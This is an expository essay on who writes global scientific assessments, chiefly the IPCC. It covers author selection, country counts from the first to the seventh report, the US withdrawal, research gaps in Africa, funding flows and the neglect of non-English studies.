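# Lessons from climate science and global health on concentrated expertise

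## What global assessments do and why their authorship is disputed

A global assessment is a report that reviews existing research for governments worldwide and explains what scientists know and how certain they are. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose volunteer authors assess climate research in cycles of five to seven years. Global health assessments include regular estimates of how many people each disease kills. In both fields, scientists from a few rich countries have long written most of the text, although the people with most to lose from drought, flood or infection often live elsewhere. Both fields have spent decades trying to address this through places for authors from poorer countries, travel money, research training, and journal rules about who gets credit for a study. The dispute over authorship concerns both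 fairness and accuracy, and measures that improve one may do little for the other.

The dispute over who writes global assessments is nearly as old as the IPCC. The UN's environment programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the panel in 1988, and only 30 countries sent delegates to its first session. According to Hannah Hughes's *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, 61 per cent of the 90 government representatives there came from eight countries: the United States, Japan, Canada, the Soviet Union, Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. A year later the panel set up a committee to bring in more developing countries, but by then the founders had fixed the author groups' tasks and working principles. Many developing countries also objected to the founders' framing of climate change as a scientific and technical question, and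 wanted it treated as a question of development.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments, which meet once or twice a year as the Panel. Three author groups, rather than the governments, do all the writing: Working Group I on physical science, Working Group II on impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III on cutting emissions. Each group produces a volume in every assessment cycle. The first assessment report, AR1, came out in 1990, and the seventh, AR7, is in preparation.

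Under the procedures appended to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC 2018), governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organizations, which are outside bodies admitted to the Panel's sessions, then nominate experts to write the report. Each government works through a "focal point", usually an office in its weather service or environment ministry. Some focal points forward every application, while others choose among them first. In *Participant Diversity* (2022), Adam Standring points out that this national selection is hard to see from outside and can depend on whether an expert is likely to agree with government policy.

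Governments elect the Bureau, a committee of scientists (34 in the sixth cycle), which selects the authors. In practice, the co-chairs of each Working Group make most of the choices, with help from a small paid staff called the technical support unit. In August 2025 the IPCC announced it had picked 664 experts for AR7 from 3,771 nominees, fewer than one in five. The selectors have to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and geographical spread, with at least one and normally two or more authors from developing countries on a team.

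Coordinating lead authors run a chapter and are responsible for its quality. Lead authors draft it, mostly by synthesizing published work, and must record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. They may ask other experts, called contributing authors, for text, graphs or data, which they may then edit or merge. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who write none of it. They must ensure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects real controversies.

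Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and governments and experts review the second. Governments then comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that condenses a volume's findings. Once a report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see how an objection was handled.

At the end of the process, governments "accept" the full chapters, endorsing them as comprehensive and balanced without debating the wording. They "approve" the summary, which delegates discuss and agree line by line while the coordinating lead authors advise on whether it still matches the chapters. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to bring it into line with the summary.

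Governments therefore control the start and end of the process, as well as its schedule and budget. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, describes a long deadlock over the timetable for AR7. One side wants all three volumes in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", the periodic review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The other wants them spread over 2028 and 2029, and objects to fitting the science to a political date. In early December 2026 governments agreed on the budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A compressed schedule would presumably be hardest on authors who have no paid help.

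Formal membership also overstates how many governments take part. Hughes estimates that only half the members regularly send anyone to the Panel's meetings and that about a quarter are really engaged. She timed the speakers at the October 2010 session in South Korea and found that ten countries used 69 per cent of the speaking time. Seven were rich Western countries; the others were Saudi Arabia, Russia and Brazil. That was one meeting, some years ago, and speaking time does not prove influence. But her account of the support units also suggests that participation is unequal. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for the unit and generally houses it at that co-chair's institution. The co-chair from a developing country gets less of the unit's time, although China, which has co-chaired Working Group I since the third report, built up its own support staff.

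### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

Most writing on these disputes takes its terms from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), who asked in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* why decision makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They define credibility as whether users find the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether users think the process that produced it was fair, unbiased and took account of their values, concerns and circumstances. Salience is the information's relevance to the decisions users face. A forecast of total rainfall may be accurate but lack salience for a farmer who needs to know when the rains will start.

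Users make these judgements, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. Authorship affects all of them, including credibility. Most ministers cannot check a climate model themselves, so they rely on proxies such as who took part and which institutions backed the work.

Cash and colleagues argue that advice must meet a minimum standard on all three counts at once. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was written for the parties to the biodiversity convention, who largely ignored it because it addressed questions they were not asking. Their example of weak legitimacy is the early IPCC, where participants from developing countries questioned the absence of their scientists and perspectives.

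The argument rests on a literature review, workshops and comparative case studies. One pair of cases concerns forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the tropics. From 1994, a centre serving the US-affiliated Pacific islands brought forecasters together with local water managers, farmers and emergency officials. The locals gave the modellers rainfall and streamflow data and explained what information they needed, and they received forecasts for particular rivers and sides of an island. Southern Africa had no such centre. An institute at Columbia University in New York partly filled the gap, but it struggled as a foreign organisation, and many farmers received forecasts late or could not interpret them.

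The contrast is suggestive, but the two regions differ in many ways besides who took part. Cash and colleagues also did not say where the thresholds lie, so anyone can explain a neglected report after the event by saying that it fell short on something. This makes the scheme more useful as a vocabulary than for prediction. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018), for example, applies it to global health under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

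### Two reasons for wanting wider authorship

Standring separates a substantive case for diverse authors from an instrumental one. The substantive case is that a wider group produces better findings. Someone who works in the Sahel may know of data that a colleague in Hamburg has never seen, or notice that a "global" conclusion rests on European measurements. The instrumental case is that more governments will accept a wider group's findings, whether or not the findings are any different. One IPCC contributor made this case bluntly in an interview that Standring quotes, saying that for a good report on climate change, "you could get half a dozen white European men to write it", but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representative.

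Cash and colleagues suggest that adding developing-country scientists to an assessment dominated by the North could raise its credibility, legitimacy and salience together, since they bring missing knowledge, ask more relevant questions and give their countries a stake in the result. But they also warn of trade-offs. A fairer process can make the science seem less credible if other scientists suspect that someone was included for political reasons. Hughes reports that many IPCC Bureau members from developed countries regarded their developing-country colleagues as political appointees.

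Wider authorship might improve an assessment's findings or only win them acceptance, and the two claims need different evidence. If it improves the findings, changing the authors should produce a better text. If it only wins acceptance, more governments could rely on the assessment even if the text stayed the same. An institution that cares mainly about acceptance may also be tempted to diversify the author list and do nothing more, and Standring thinks the IPCC often reduces diversity to box-ticking.

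### From nomination to use

A remedy for narrow authorship has to succeed at four steps. An expert from an under-represented country must be nominated and selected, she must be heard in discussions, her contributions must change the text, and governments and other readers must then accept that text and use it.

An invented case shows how a remedy can succeed at first and then stall. Suppose a fund pays for an extra author from a low-income country on every chapter. Ana, a hydrologist in Mozambique, joins a chapter on drought. The fund covers her fares, the chapter's leaders assign her the pages on small farms, and she persuades her colleagues that crop losses in the region are larger than the draft states. Her evidence is in ministry reports written in Portuguese. The IPCC's real rules allow such sources, but they give priority to peer-reviewed papers, require the author team to vouch for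 the quality of anything else, and require an English summary of each document. Ana teaches full time and has no assistant, so she does not finish this work by the deadline, and the draft's sentence on crop losses stays unchanged.

Ana's appointment would look like a success both in a count of authors by country and in her answer to a survey about whether her colleagues had listened. Only someone who compared the drafts would find that nothing had changed. Even if she had got her sentence into the chapter, delegates could still have left it out of the summary.

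Under the acceptance argument, the first link can lead directly to the last, since a government may trust a report because its own scientists are named on the title page. It is unclear how long that trust would last if those scientists went home and said that nobody had listened to them.

Most kinds of evidence reach only part of the chain:

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
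|---|---|---|
| Counts of authors | Nomination and selection | No information on what the authors did |
| Maps of published research | The supply of local studies, which limits both who gets nominated and what the text can cite | Misses unpublished and unindexed work |
| Surveys and interviews | Voice in the room | Depends on memory and candour |
| Drafts and review comments | Changes to the text | Misses what people settled in conversation |
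| Case histories | Any link, including acceptance and use | One case, with no view of what would otherwise have happened |
| Before-and-after tests of journal rules | Who gets authorship of the underlying studies | Other things change at the same time |
| Programme evaluations, career tracking and natural experiments (where chance or a policy change creates comparable groups) | Whether qualified people exist, and stay, to be nominated | Far removed from the text of any assessment |
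| Argument | What should count as success | Cannot show that a remedy worked |

### Why the country figures disagree

The share of IPCC experts who come from poorer countries depends on how countries are grouped. The IPCC reports that 51 per cent of the experts for its seventh assessment (AR7) come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition, a UN label for most of the former Soviet republics and several Balkan states. Tandon's analysis for the news site Carbon Brief, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (2025), put the share from the Global South at 42 per cent.

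Most of that gap exists because many authors work outside their countries of citizenship. Tandon used the country of each author's institution because older IPCC reports do not give citizenship. When she sorted the same authors by citizenship, half were from the Global South, about fifty more people than when she sorted by institution. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Thirteen authors work at institutions in Saudi Arabia, but only five are Saudi citizens. Place of work is probably the better guide to which countries' laboratories and budgets support a report, though citizenship may matter more to a government looking for its own nationals on the author list.

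Sources also group countries differently. The IPCC's *Guidance on Developed and Developing Countries Categories* (2023) explains that members asked for a list of developing countries before the 2023 Bureau elections. The UN's lawyers replied that no overall definition existed, so the secretariat used an annex to a UN economic report. The annex lists 41 developed countries, 137 developing ones and 17 in transition. For elections, the IPCC customarily counts countries in transition as developing, which puts 154 of its 195 members in that group, including Singapore, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia. Carbon Brief groups countries by geography and defines the Global South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand.

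Global health researchers mostly use a third scheme, "low- and middle-income countries", which covers every economy below the World Bank's high-income threshold. The three schemes classify even ordinary cases differently. Albania counts as developing in IPCC elections, as part of the Global North for Carbon Brief, and as upper-middle income in the World Bank's 2025–26 list. Under the same three schemes, Bahrain is developing, part of the Global South and high-income.

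Income groups also change, because the World Bank reclassifies countries every July by national income per person. Its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists six countries that had just moved up. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census had cut the estimate of its population by 11.7 per cent, and Jordan moved up because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than they had thought. A study of authors from low-income countries would exclude Togolese authors if it used the new list, although none of them had moved country or grown richer.

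How countries are classified matters most for the poorest ones. In the sixth cycle, the IPCC drew 44 per cent of its authors from developing countries and economies in transition, but Standring found that low- and lower-middle-income economies supplied only 14 per cent.

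## Counts of IPCC authors by country, from the first report to the seventh

Around 100 people wrote the IPCC's first assessment, AR1, in 1990, and about eleven of them worked in the Global South. Tandon (2023), in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, reports that this share rose to 38 per cent in AR6, while the number of countries with at least one author rose from about 20 to 87. For AR7 the share is 42 per cent, the highest for any full assessment. Authors are counted throughout by the country of their institution.

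The early figures are unreliable because the IPCC's secretariat kept no proper records for the first three cycles, and AR1 had so few authors that one person shifts the Global South's share by a full percentage point. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team*, put that share at 10 per cent. Her 2023 method note places all of Asia in the Global South and her 2025 note excludes Japan, yet both analyses give 38 per cent for AR6. Japan had 32 AR6 authors according to *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, climatechange.ie's copy of an older Carbon Brief count. Moving them would have changed the share by about four points, so the 2023 note probably left out the exception for Japan.

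Much of the change comes from the United States, whose institutions supplied almost 30 per cent of authors in AR1 and around 10 per cent in AR6. Its share fell by some 20 points, while the South's rose by 27. Most other regions held their share or increased it. The number of US authors still rose, from about 30 to 74, because the teams grew sevenfold.

The Global South remains underrepresented relative to its population. It has 84 per cent of the world's people and has supplied 31 per cent of IPCC authors since 1990. Population is a demanding benchmark, because authors are not chosen from the general public. Comparing the number of authors with the number of climate researchers in each country would be a better test of the selection process.

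### Differences between the Working Groups

Working Group I, on physical science, has consistently had the lowest share of authors from the Global South. In AR5, 68 per cent of its 255 authors came from Europe and North America, according to Quartz. Working Group III, on cutting emissions, has often had the highest Global South share, but Working Group II has overtaken it in AR7.

The co-chairs' progress reports to governments give more detail on the last two cycles, using the IPCC's own country categories. The table below draws on the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), *Report by Working Group II* (2025) and *Report by Working Group III* (2025), with percentages calculated from the headcounts.

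| Working Group | AR6 authors | From developing countries and economies in transition | AR7 authors | From developing countries and economies in transition | Same countries' share of AR7 nominees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (physical science) | 230 | 97 (42%) | 193 | 88 (46%) | 48% |
| II (impacts and adaptation) | 261 | 115 (44%) | 249 | 139 (56%) | 51% |
| III (cutting emissions) | 226 | 109 (48%) | 222 | 113 (51%) | 49% |

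Working Group I has nine fewer authors from developing countries and economies in transition than it had in AR6, but they form a larger share of the team only because the number from developed countries fell faster, from 133 to 105. Across all three groups, the number of authors from developing countries and economies in transition rose by a net 19, with Working Group II alone adding 24.

The two groups also changed for different reasons. In Working Group I, the share of nominees from developing countries and economies in transition rose from 40 to 48 per cent between the cycles. Their share of the selected authors was slightly lower than that, so the gain came from the nominations. In Working Group II, their share of nominees rose only from 48 to 51 per cent, but their share of the selected authors rose by twelve points. Funding helped, as the Panel had agreed to pay for 130 trips for authors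 from these countries, though the co-chairs say they still had to weigh funding limits when choosing authors.

About 23 per cent of African nominees were selected for each of Working Groups I and II. For Asian nominees the rate was 13 per cent in Working Group I and 9 per cent in Working Group II, lower than for Europeans. The number of African authors in Working Group II grew from 25 to 44, while the number from Asia fell from 42 to 32. Asia's low rates do not necessarily mean a loss for poor countries, because some Asian governments may forward more names and the region includes Japan and China.

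### One author, several countries

Of the 664 AR7 authors, 51 per cent are from developing countries and economies in transition, 50 per cent are citizens of a Global South country, and 42 per cent work in one. This difference between citizenship and workplace probably also explains why the IPCC counts 111 countries among them and Tandon, who counted countries of work, only 90. The IPCC does not define its figure, but the Working Group I co-chairs report "62 citizenships" in their team. Working Group II alone has authors from 91 countries, one more than Tandon found in all three groups.

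The gap between counts by citizenship and counts by workplace seems to be growing. Among roughly 4,000 author entries up to 2023, Tandon found fewer than 60 that paired a Northern country with a Southern one, although the IPCC recorded citizenship separately only from AR5 onwards. In AR7 alone, the two counts differ by about fifty people. In the IPCC's special report on cities, due in 2027, 39 of the 97 authors work at Southern institutions, but 51 are Southern citizens. Between AR6 and AR7, the Southern share of authors rose by seven points by the IPCC's own count but by four points by workplace, so some of the recent increase probably comes from Southern citizens employed in the North.

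Africa may be the clearest case. The IPCC's progress report *Gender Action Team* (2026) puts the continent's share of AR7 authors at 15.7 per cent, or about 104 people. Tandon found only around 70 at African institutions. If the IPCC sorted authors by citizenship, about a third of the African authors work on another continent.

Yamina Saheb, for example, an energy policy analyst who worked on AR6, comes from Algeria, holds French and Algerian citizenship and works in Paris. She told Tandon that the French focal point warned her that competition would be "extremely tough" and advised her to apply through Algeria, which nominated her with French support. The IPCC's data list her as an Algerian citizen working in France, so she is a Southern author by citizenship and a Northern one by workplace. Other scientists apply through Northern institutions because they find it easier.

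### Which countries supply authors

The average for the South can rise while many countries still have no authors. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted authors by country in the first four assessments and found that 45 per cent of countries had never had one. All were "non-Annex I" countries, the UN climate treaty's category for most developing countries.

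They then tested which national characteristics predict the number of authors. Because a few countries have hundreds of authors and many have none, they used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely. Income per person, population, English-speaking status and levels of tertiary education were all statistically significant. Among non-Annex I countries, participation was 2.5 times as high from English-speaking countries as from the rest.

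African countries had more authors than their demographic and economic data would predict, while South American and Asian countries had fewer. The small islands of Oceania were the most under-represented group. Africa still had few authors, but factors such as low incomes and small university systems could account for this, which suggests that fairer selection alone would not have closed the gap. The AR7 figures also suggest this, because African nominees are already more likely than average to be selected, but Africa supplied only 9 per cent of nominees in Working Group I and 12 per cent in Working Group II.

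The effect of English is harder to interpret. Drafting in a second language is an obstacle, but many English-speaking developing countries are former British colonies whose universities kept ties with Britain, and a regression on national data cannot easily separate the effect of language from the effect of those ties. The counts also stop in 2007.

Developing countries supplied 44 per cent of AR6 authors, and Standring puts the share from low- and lower-middle-income economies at 14 per cent. About two-thirds of the developing-country authors therefore came from the group's richer members, which include China, Brazil and Singapore. The IPCC could raise the developing-country share further without appointing more authors from poor countries.

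### The US withdrawal

In February 2025 the US State Department stopped nominating experts and paying for authors' travel. US officials missed that month's IPCC session in Hangzhou, their country's first absence since 1988, and the next session in Lima. NASA ended its contract for Working Group III's support unit, and the co-chairs began rebuilding the lost capacity in Germany and Luxembourg. "Without the U.S., the IPCC fails," Benjamin Horton, director of the Earth Observatory of Singapore, told The Japan Times (2025).

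American scientists found another way to be nominated, through the IPCC's observer organizations. In March 2025, ten US universities, colleges and research institutes with observer status formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU). According to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, the alliance had nominated just over 280 people by the end of April.

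The selectors chose 55 authors from US institutions for AR7, a quarter fewer than the 74 in AR6. Federal science lost the most authors. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and ocean agency, had eight authors in AR6 and has one in AR7. That author was due to retire in April 2025.

The US retreat accounts for at most half of the Global South's latest gain. Had US institutions kept their AR6 share of about 10 per cent, they would have 68 authors in AR7, 13 more than they do. Even if all 13 had displaced authors from the Global South, the South's share would still be 40 per cent instead of 42.

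In January 2026 President Trump ordered a formal withdrawal from the IPCC. The order changed little for the authors, because the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. The IPCC replied that participation stays open to all UN members "with or without a formal announcement". More than 70 US citizens and US-based experts, some of them on committees rather than author teams, were to continue in their roles. In September 2026 the alliance was still teaching others how to register as reviewers of the AR7 drafts. But if the US government does not take part, it will have no say when other governments approve the summaries.

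The loss of money may matter more. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the US exit calculated that the United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, and nothing in 2025. Philanthropies now help to pay for American authors' travel, but authors from developing countries depend on the IPCC's own fund, which has lost its largest donor. In October 2026 governments ended a week of talks in Addis Ababa without agreeing a budget, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting described a "serious funding crisis". Governments settled the 2027 budget in early December, according to Carbon Brief's later *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*. Other countries raised their contributions when the first Trump administration cut US funding in 2017, and they may do so again. If they do not, the withdrawal could reduce participation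 from developing countries more than it reduces American participation.

### Inside the author teams

Counts by citizenship or workplace don't show where authors trained or whom they work with. Esteve Corbera, Laura Calvet Mir, Hannah Hughes and Matthew Paterson studied both in a 2016 article on the roughly 270 Working Group III authors for AR5. Paterson summarized the article in *Whose Views?*, a blog post for the Centre for International Policy Studies in Ottawa. They used the authors' careers to map links between countries and between institutions. Many authors representing Southern countries had trained in the North, particularly in Britain or the United States. Those two countries were at the centre of the network, well ahead of other rich ones. Brazilian and Indian authors had much closer ties to the Northern core than Chinese or Russian authors did.

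Career data cannot establish Paterson's conclusion that these authors took on forms of knowledge "arguably suiting Northern interests". A foreign degree may reflect what was available at home more than a person's views. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on three assessments, told Tandon that he took his doctorate in France and that Brazil had little climate expertise when he started with the IPCC.

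The same study found a core of 20 to 30 people, about one author in ten, who worked together extensively and regularly. Most were continental Europeans working on large models of future emissions, often through institutes such as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. A headcount doesn't measure these connections, so it gives each member of the core the same weight as a lead author who joins without knowing any of the others.

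It also counts a chapter's coordinating lead authors and its review editors equally. The IPCC's data distinguish these roles only from AR4 onwards. The lists also record appointments, regardless of how much work people go on to do. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired Working Group II in AR6, told Tandon that the long cycle led to a noticeable "drop off" in involvement among the authors with the least resources, often those from the Global South. Those who did not formally resign still count towards AR6's 38 per cent.

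## Maps of the climate literature and its geographic gaps

An IPCC author who stays active through the whole assessment cycle still has little to work with if nobody has studied her region. The IPCC does no research of its own, so its authors assess published work and rate each finding by how much good evidence supports it and how well the studies agree. If a region has few studies, teams from Kinshasa and Cambridge would both have to give findings about it a low rating, unless one team knew of work the other could not find.

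The research the IPCC cites is more concentrated in rich countries than its author teams are. In AR6, 42 per cent of Working Group I's authors came from developing countries and economies in transition. Connors and Chavelli (2023), in *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report*, looked up who wrote the works this group cited, and estimated that more than 80 per cent of those researchers worked in the global north. Three-quarters of the cited works had at least one author in the United States or Britain. The figures for IPCC authors and cited researchers use different country groups, but that probably explains little of so large a difference.

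### Where researchers have looked for climate impacts

Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, mapped where researchers have documented effects of climate. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large journal indexes, and retrieved about 602,000 papers. They read some 2,400 abstracts themselves and recorded whether each concerned an observed impact, what had changed, and which climate variable drove the change. Then they trained a language model on those decisions, along with studies that AR5 had cited, and used it to classify the rest. They estimated that about 102,000 papers were relevant, with a range of 64,000 to 164,000. The range is wide because the model made many mistakes. Its F1 score, which balances missed papers against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.71.

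A second program picked out place names and assigned each paper to squares on a world grid, splitting the paper's weight if it covered several. The team compared the result with temperature and rainfall trends since 1951. They attributed a local trend to human influence if natural variability could not explain it and it matched or exceeded what climate models simulate with human emissions included. Such trends cover 80 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica, and 85 per cent of people live in the areas affected. Research on their effects is much less evenly spread, as the table shows (the first and third rows were calculated by subtraction from the published figures).

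| Local evidence | Share of people in low-income countries | Share of people in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| No trend yet attributable to human influence | 27% | 9% |
| Attributable trend, fewer than 5 studies per square | 23% | 3% |
| Attributable trend, 5 to 20 studies | 33% | 7% |
| Attributable trend, more than 20 studies | 17% | 81% |

Callaghan and colleagues call this difference an "attribution gap". They found that 88 per cent of people in high-income countries live where there is an attributable trend and at least five studies per square, against 50 per cent in low-income countries. They also compared the shares in the second row, 23 and 3 per cent, where there is a trend but fewer studies. The first row, which covers people in places without an attributable trend, may matter as much. A place can lack such a trend because its climate has changed little, but in central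 sub-Saharan Africa the reason may be a shortage of measurements. The comparison of 23 with 3 per cent leaves those people out, so it may understate the problem.

The map is a better guide to where researchers have worked than to what they have established. Only 8 per cent of the relevant abstracts that the team coded by hand explicitly linked an impact to climate change, and nobody checked the quality of the papers. Splitting a paper's weight also lowers the scores of large countries that researchers study mainly at national level. The team adjusted its search until it returned the impact studies in AR5's tables, which favours work similar to what the IPCC already cites. Much research in French or in ministry reports may exist for a square with few papers, and the map provides no way to estimate how much.

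Newer maps of other parts of the literature have found similar gaps. Callaghan, Banisch and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning map of climate policy literature reveals disparities between scientific attention*, classified 84,990 papers on policies for cutting emissions and compared them with a list of 7,551 actual policies. They found particularly few studies per policy in Africa, but warn that a search of work indexed in English may miss research from sub-Saharan Africa. Sietsma, Theokritoff and colleagues (2024) found that most evidence on adaptation policy comes from the Global North. In health, *Mapping the Climate-Health Evidence Base (2007-2023)* (2026) covers 22,695 records, which are skewed so strongly towards the United States that worldwide totals may largely reflect American research. The agreement between these maps is weaker evidence than it seems, because several share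 authors and methods, and most draw on indexes dominated by English.

### Who writes the papers

Research on poorer countries often has no local author. *Tracing primary sources of funding* (North, Hastie and colleagues, 2022) found 12,561 journal articles on climate in Africa published up to October 2018. Only 42 per cent had an author at an African institution, according to Research Professional News' *Less than half of research papers had African authors*. The share seems to be higher where the work requires people working locally. An earlier study of adaptation research, cited in Overland and colleagues' funding study (described below), found that half the papers about Africa had an African first author.

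*Who shapes climate impacts research?* (Burattini Freire, Madruga de Brito and Nunes Carvalho, 2026) examines collaborations in more than 40,000 papers. In its preliminary results, high-income countries account for over 60 per cent of authorships. Britain connects twice as many collaborations within the African research community as South Africa does. Partnerships between richer and poorer countries have become more common, but after adjusting for how much each country publishes, the team found that rich countries' tendency to write with one another had not weakened.

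The imbalance is larger among the most cited researchers. Tandon (2026), in *Cited 23 June 2026*, reports that 4 per cent of the 500 most cited authors in a new database of 1.8 million climate publications come from the Global South. But citations build up over decades, so the ranking reflects who was working in the 1990s as well as who is working now. The choice of publications also favours established authors. According to Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos*, the database starts with works that the IPCC has cited and adds their references, publications that cite the IPCC, and the contents of 22 specialist journals, so it omits local studies outside these groups.

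A region can have few visible studies because nobody measured its weather, nobody funded research there, the main indexes leave the work out, or journals charge more than its scientists can afford.

### From missing rain gauges to a low-confidence finding

In May 2023, floods and landslides killed at least 595 people around Lake Kivu, on the border between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists who study extreme events soon after they happen, tried to find out whether climate change had made the rain heavier or more likely. They needed a long local rainfall record to judge how rare the rain was, and climate models that reproduce the region's rainfall.

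World Weather Attribution's *Limited data prevent assessment of role of climate change in deadly floods* (2023) reports that the team found readings for 2 May from only six weather stations, four of which had recorded their wettest day. Five gridded datasets, which estimate rainfall between stations using satellites or weather models, put the heaviest rain in different places. Some data showed heavy rain increasing over the years, some decreasing, and some no trend. The team therefore gave up on a formal attribution. The team included researchers from Rwanda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Kenya, so a lack of African scientists does not explain the failure.

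The same thing happened after floods killed at least 33 people in Kinshasa in April 2025. World Weather Attribution's *High vulnerability and exposure main driver behind Kinshasa's deadly floods* (2025) used data from two weather stations in the city, but their available records ended in 2023. One gridded dataset suggested that climate change had made such rain much more likely, while two others showed no change. According to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, the group had by then produced seven inconclusive studies, four of them on Africa. Both Congolese studies cite poor access to weather data as well as a shortage of it, so some useful records may exist that researchers cannot obtain.

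AR6 came out before either flood, but the same shortage affected it. weADAPT's *Impacts, adaptation options and investment areas for a climate-resilient Central Africa* (2023), a summary of AR6, attributes the low confidence in changes in the region's extreme rainfall to a "severe lack of station data". In the Summary for Policymakers, a map of observed changes shows regions with limited data in grey (World Economic Forum, 2021).

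Poverty is only one reason for poor records. *Weather and Climate Extreme Events in a Changing Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's AR6, found "insufficient data and a lack of agreement" on trends in heavy rain over the Arabian Peninsula, which includes several rich states, and over the Russian Arctic. It rated confidence as low for both regions. West Siberia had enough measurements for high confidence that heavy rain had intensified, but confidence in a human contribution was low because there was so little research on the cause. More rain gauges would help in the first two regions, while West Siberia mainly needs studies of existing data.

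These gaps weaken findings about the past more than they weaken forecasts. The IPCC's *Regional Fact Sheet Africa* projects with high confidence that heavy rain will become more frequent and intense almost everywhere on the continent as the world warms. Climate models can support that projection without a long record from Lake Kivu, but a Congolese official who wants to know whether warming has already made floods worse gets no clear answer.

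### Who pays for research on Africa

Overland, Sagbakken and colleagues (2021), in *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa*, used Dimensions, a database of 4.5 million research grants worth $1.51 trillion that 521 funders made between 1990 and 2020. A keyword search suggested that at most 3.8 per cent of the world's spending on climate research concerned African topics. Five people then read the title and abstract of every African project the search had found and removed false matches, which reduced the total for these projects from more than $1.2 billion to $620 million.

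The 3.8 per cent comes from the uncorrected search. The true share may be lower, but halving it would be wrong, because the worldwide total presumably contains false matches too, and nobody checked it by hand.

Institutions in Europe and North America received 78 per cent of the $620 million, and African institutions received 14.5 per cent, or about $89 million over three decades. Multiplying that 14.5 per cent by the share of the world's climate research money spent on studying Africa suggests that African institutions got roughly half of one per cent of the world total to study their own continent. This rough estimate is too low for two reasons. Overland and colleagues assigned each joint project to the country of its lead institution, so money that a British university passed on to a Kenyan partner counts as British. And only one of the 521 funders, South Africa's National Research Foundation,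 is African. Overland and colleagues argue that African governments spend so little on research that the omission hardly matters, but few of those governments publish the figures needed to check this.

Who controls the money may matter as much as the amount. British, European and North American funders often require an institution from their own country to lead, which lets that institution choose the research questions. Across African countries, Overland and colleagues found almost no correlation between vulnerability to climate change and research funding (r = 0.09). Former British colonies, except Egypt and Nigeria, were better funded than most other countries. Research on the Democratic Republic of Congo received about $7 million, though the country's capital alone has close to 18 million people.

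The IPCC used these funding figures to document the shortage in AR6's chapter on Africa, but it had no budget for new research.

### Language, indexing and paywalls

Some existing research never reaches an assessment. Connors and Chavelli estimate that 11 of the roughly 13,500 works Working Group I cited in AR6 were in a language other than English. Authors read more non-English work than they cite. In a survey of over 150 authors and review editors, around 20 per cent said their chapter had assessed work in other languages, including Arabic, Bangla and Chinese.

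Most evidence on the size of this loss comes from biodiversity research. Amano and 62 collaborators screened more than 419,000 peer-reviewed papers in 16 languages and found about 1,200 non-English studies that tested conservation measures, according to Axios' *The science that isn't seen because it's not in English* (2021). The Biodiversity Consultancy's *The role of non-English-language science in biodiversity assessments* (2023) describes another study, which covered 37 countries where English is not an official language. In those countries' national biodiversity reports, 65 per cent of the references were not in English, compared with 3.4 per cent in the assessments by IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel modelled partly on the IPCC. The loss is probably smaller in climate physics, where researchers everywhere publish in English, and larger in research on local farming or flood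 damage.

Five of the ten journals that Working Group I cited most do not offer free access by default. Journals that are free to read often charge authors instead, so a scientist without a grant may be able to read the literature but not afford to publish in it. Paywalls and author fees are a plausible cause of the gaps, but Connors and Chavelli did not measure how many papers go unread or unwritten because of them.

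### Whether wider sources would lower the standard

Using more languages is the easiest remedy to defend. The 1,200 conservation studies came from peer-reviewed journals, so including them need not lower the standard of evidence. Lynch and colleagues argue that leaving out non-English studies can bias a result, because they may cover different species or ecosystems and find effects of a different size. Their example is research on wildlife and wind farms, much of it in Spanish and German, which English-language papers rarely cite.

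Appointing authors who speak more languages has not been enough to bring non-English research into assessments. Lynch, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2021), in *Culturally diverse expert teams have yet to bring comprehensive linguistic diversity*, examined eight IPBES assessments and found that even linguistically diverse teams rarely consulted non-English work. IPBES had encouraged them to consult it and, according to the US Geological Survey, had a task force for this. One likely obstacle is the labour of searching. Amano's team found about one usable study for every 350 papers it screened, and volunteer authors cannot search on that scale. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (2025) proposes that software could do some of this searching, including in reports published outside journals.

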